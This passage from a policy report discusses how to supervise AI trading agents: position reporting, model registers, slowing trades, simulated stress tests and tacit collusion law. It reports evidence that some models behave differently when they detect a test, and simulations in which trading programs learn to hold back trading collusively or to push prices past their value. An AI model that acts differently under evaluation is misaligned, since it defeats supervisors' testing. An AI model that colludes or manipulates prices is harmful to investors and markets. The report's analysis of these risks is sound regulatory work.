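Borrowing limits address that broader kind of selling, and the UK government bond market provides real-world evidence. In autumn 2022, funds that had borrowed to buy government bonds for pension schemes faced about £13 billion in margin calls on interest-rate contracts and sold bonds to pay them. The selling overwhelmed the market until the Bank of England began buying. These funds now hold larger reserves. After war in the Middle East pushed up interest rates in early 2026, the margin calls were about £0.4 billion, according to the Bank of England. The improvement was partly due to a smaller shock and investors' different positions, and the market also had willing buyers.

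### Knowing who holds what

Bank officials could follow that episode because they collect data on loans secured by government bonds. The data showed that hedge funds' net borrowing fell by about 40 percent, from £100 billion in December 2025, and then rose to about £85 billion by late June. They also show that a few funds with similar strategies account for much of the borrowing. Supervisors have no comparable data on AI agents that trade shares.

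The SEC has a rule for identifying large traders, but it applies only to those who trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month. An average agent account would have to be about 12,000 times larger to trade $20 million at once. Brokers could instead report, for each stock, the combined positions of all the agents they serve and how much the owners had borrowed. The cost would be modest for a broker that already has the data. Daily totals would still miss agents that crowded into a stock and sold it within an hour, and a leaked total would show other traders which positions might soon be for sale.

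The committee's November discussion, as Business Quarter describes it, suggests a more basic need for firms to be able to establish which system started a transaction, whom that system represented and what authority it had. Without that information, a broker can't separate an agent's orders from its owner's, and totals of agents' orders mean little.

A register of shared models would go further by recording which model and version made each decision. EU firms already put a code for the algorithm in their transaction reports, but each firm chooses its own codes, so the codes don't show when two firms use the same language model. China's 2024 program-trading rules come closer to such a register. They require investors who trade by program to report the name, version and developer of their software, along with their type of strategy and how much they have borrowed.

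In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed a similar measure, which would have let its staff inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and the commission withdrew the plan in 2020. That objection is weaker for a register, because a model's name reveals far less than source code. A stronger objection is that the name may not be enough to show which agents will trade alike. Different models often agree, as the panel studies found, and copies of one model can disagree if they read different data.

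The register would be most useful when one model went wrong. In Kohli's simulation, the damage depended heavily on how many clients relied on the faulty model. A supervisor who knew that number could tell how far prices might fall and which brokers to call.

### Diversity and slower trading

Regulators could also try to keep traders from all using one model, for example by limiting one supplier's share of the market or stopping brokers from giving one model away free. The correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, 0.70 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families, allow a rough estimate of the benefit for a large crowd:

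| How the crowd is divided | Average correlation | Most independent agents it can equal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Two models, half each | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Ten models, a tenth each | 0.43 | 2.3 |

Going from one model to ten adds less than one independent opinion, and some customers would have to use a model they like less. Protection against a fault in one supplier's model is a better reason to want diversity.

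Spreading trades over time has more support. In early 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as much in UK government bonds as pension funds and insurers had sold before the Bank stepped in during 2022, or about a quarter more when measured by sensitivity to interest rates. The 2022 sales happened within a week and caused serious disruption, while the 2026 sales took about a month and the market kept working. Larger reserves and willing buyers also set 2026 apart, but the comparison fits Kohli's simulation, in which spreading each trade over five days cut the worst-case fall by about a quarter.

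This is consistent with the square-root law, in which an order's peak impact hardly depends on its speed. The law describes impact while an order is running. Impact fades afterwards, so sales on Thursday start from a price that has partly recovered from Monday's sales. The measurements behind the law also come from traders who had time to be patient.

Spreading out purchases would reduce profits for owners with short-lived information. The drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found after headlines lasted two days, so a rule that spread purchases over five days would remove much of the profit. Other traders could learn to buy ahead of orders they knew were coming. US brokers also have a duty to seek the best price reasonably available for each customer, which is hard to reconcile with delaying an order for the good of the market.

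A broker could reduce the conflict by combining its agents' orders in the same stock, since customers who trade as one buyer keep more of an edge than customers who compete. Ten brokers could also keep more of the edge by coordinating, but they would be forming a cartel if they agreed among themselves how much to buy, so a common limit would have to come from an exchange or a regulator.

### Rehearsing with simulated agents

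Central banks already run exercises in which firms say how they would respond to a crisis, learn what the others did and respond again. The Bank of England found in its first exercise of this kind that lenders might tighten the terms of loans against government bonds just when borrowers needed cash, which no single firm's stress test would have shown.

Project Logos applies the idea to AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers will compare them with traders that follow simple rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, and try out interventions, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which listed the project as ongoing in June. Breeden has suggested that one intervention might be to build public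 goals into the agents' objectives.

That last idea conflicts with the agents' duty to their owners. After true bad news, the agents that sell first get the best price, and an agent instructed to be considerate sells later for less. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to remove the instruction. It could work only if every agent had it, and it would stop working once somebody wrote an agent without it.

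Simulated tests are inexpensive to run, and supervisors can repeat them whenever a new model comes out. But Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent that recognises a simulated market might keep its positions there but sell in a real one. The designers also choose how orders move prices, so a test is more convincing as a comparison of two agents or two safeguards in the same market than as a prediction of how big a crash would be.

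### Who bears the cost of limits

Most of these tools have a fixed cost. A large trading firm can pay for testing, reporting and legal advice with one good week's profit, but a person with $1,670 in an agent account cannot. Rules meant to prevent crowding could therefore leave the edges to firms that already have the fastest data and the lowest costs. Some financial institutions have begun to restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts, which shields the institutions' own services from competition even when the aim is safety. The November report discussed these restrictions and the lack of agreed rules on who is liable when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

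The objection is weakest for rules that treat every order alike, such as price pauses, and strongest for rules that apply only to AI agents, because an older program making the same trade would be exempt. Placing the duties on brokers reduces the problem, since one system can cover all of a broker's customers, but this approach favours large brokers over small ones.

### Collusion without an agreement

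Programs that learn to trade less than they would under competition, as those of Dou, Goldstein and Ji did, raise a separate legal problem because they could keep profits high without anyone breaking the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a case needs an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. EU law also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of cooperation, but the courts look for some direct or indirect contact between the firms, and programs that see only prices have no such contact.

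Using the same software does not substitute for an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court found that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade by each licensing the same pricing software. Traders who subscribe to the same AI model are in much the same position. The legal risk grows if the supplier pools its customers' confidential data. The US Justice Department sued the rental software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords shared such data through its pricing tool. An AI company that used one fund's private orders to advise another would invite the same accusation.

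Securities law offers another route, but US law depends on the trader's state of mind. Its main ban on manipulative trading covers trades made to induce others to buy or sell, and it is unclear whose purpose counts when a program has learned a strategy that nobody designed. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on effects. It covers orders likely to give false or misleading signals about a price and does not require proof of intent. The planning programs that learned to push a price past its value and sell to trend followers might well fall under it. A program that buys too little gives no false signal, and the law does not oblige anyone to trade on what they know.

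One way to close the gap is to examine the strategy itself instead of looking for an agreement. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing programs that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. A supervisor could apply this idea to trading by running a program in a simulated market, making one rival trade heavily and checking whether the program retaliates. This test would catch the price-trigger strategy but miss over-pruning, which involves no reaction to rivals. It could also wrongly flag a trend follower, which buys more after a price jump for reasons unrelated to punishment.

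Supervisors can make tacit collusion harder to sustain without having to prove it. In the simulations, programs that relied on price triggers held back their trading less as their number grew, so letting more informed traders into a market weakens collusion. But many of those traders would then crowd into the same edges. A registration fee or data charge that reduced the number of traders would ease the crowding, but it would also make it easier for the remaining firms to hold back.
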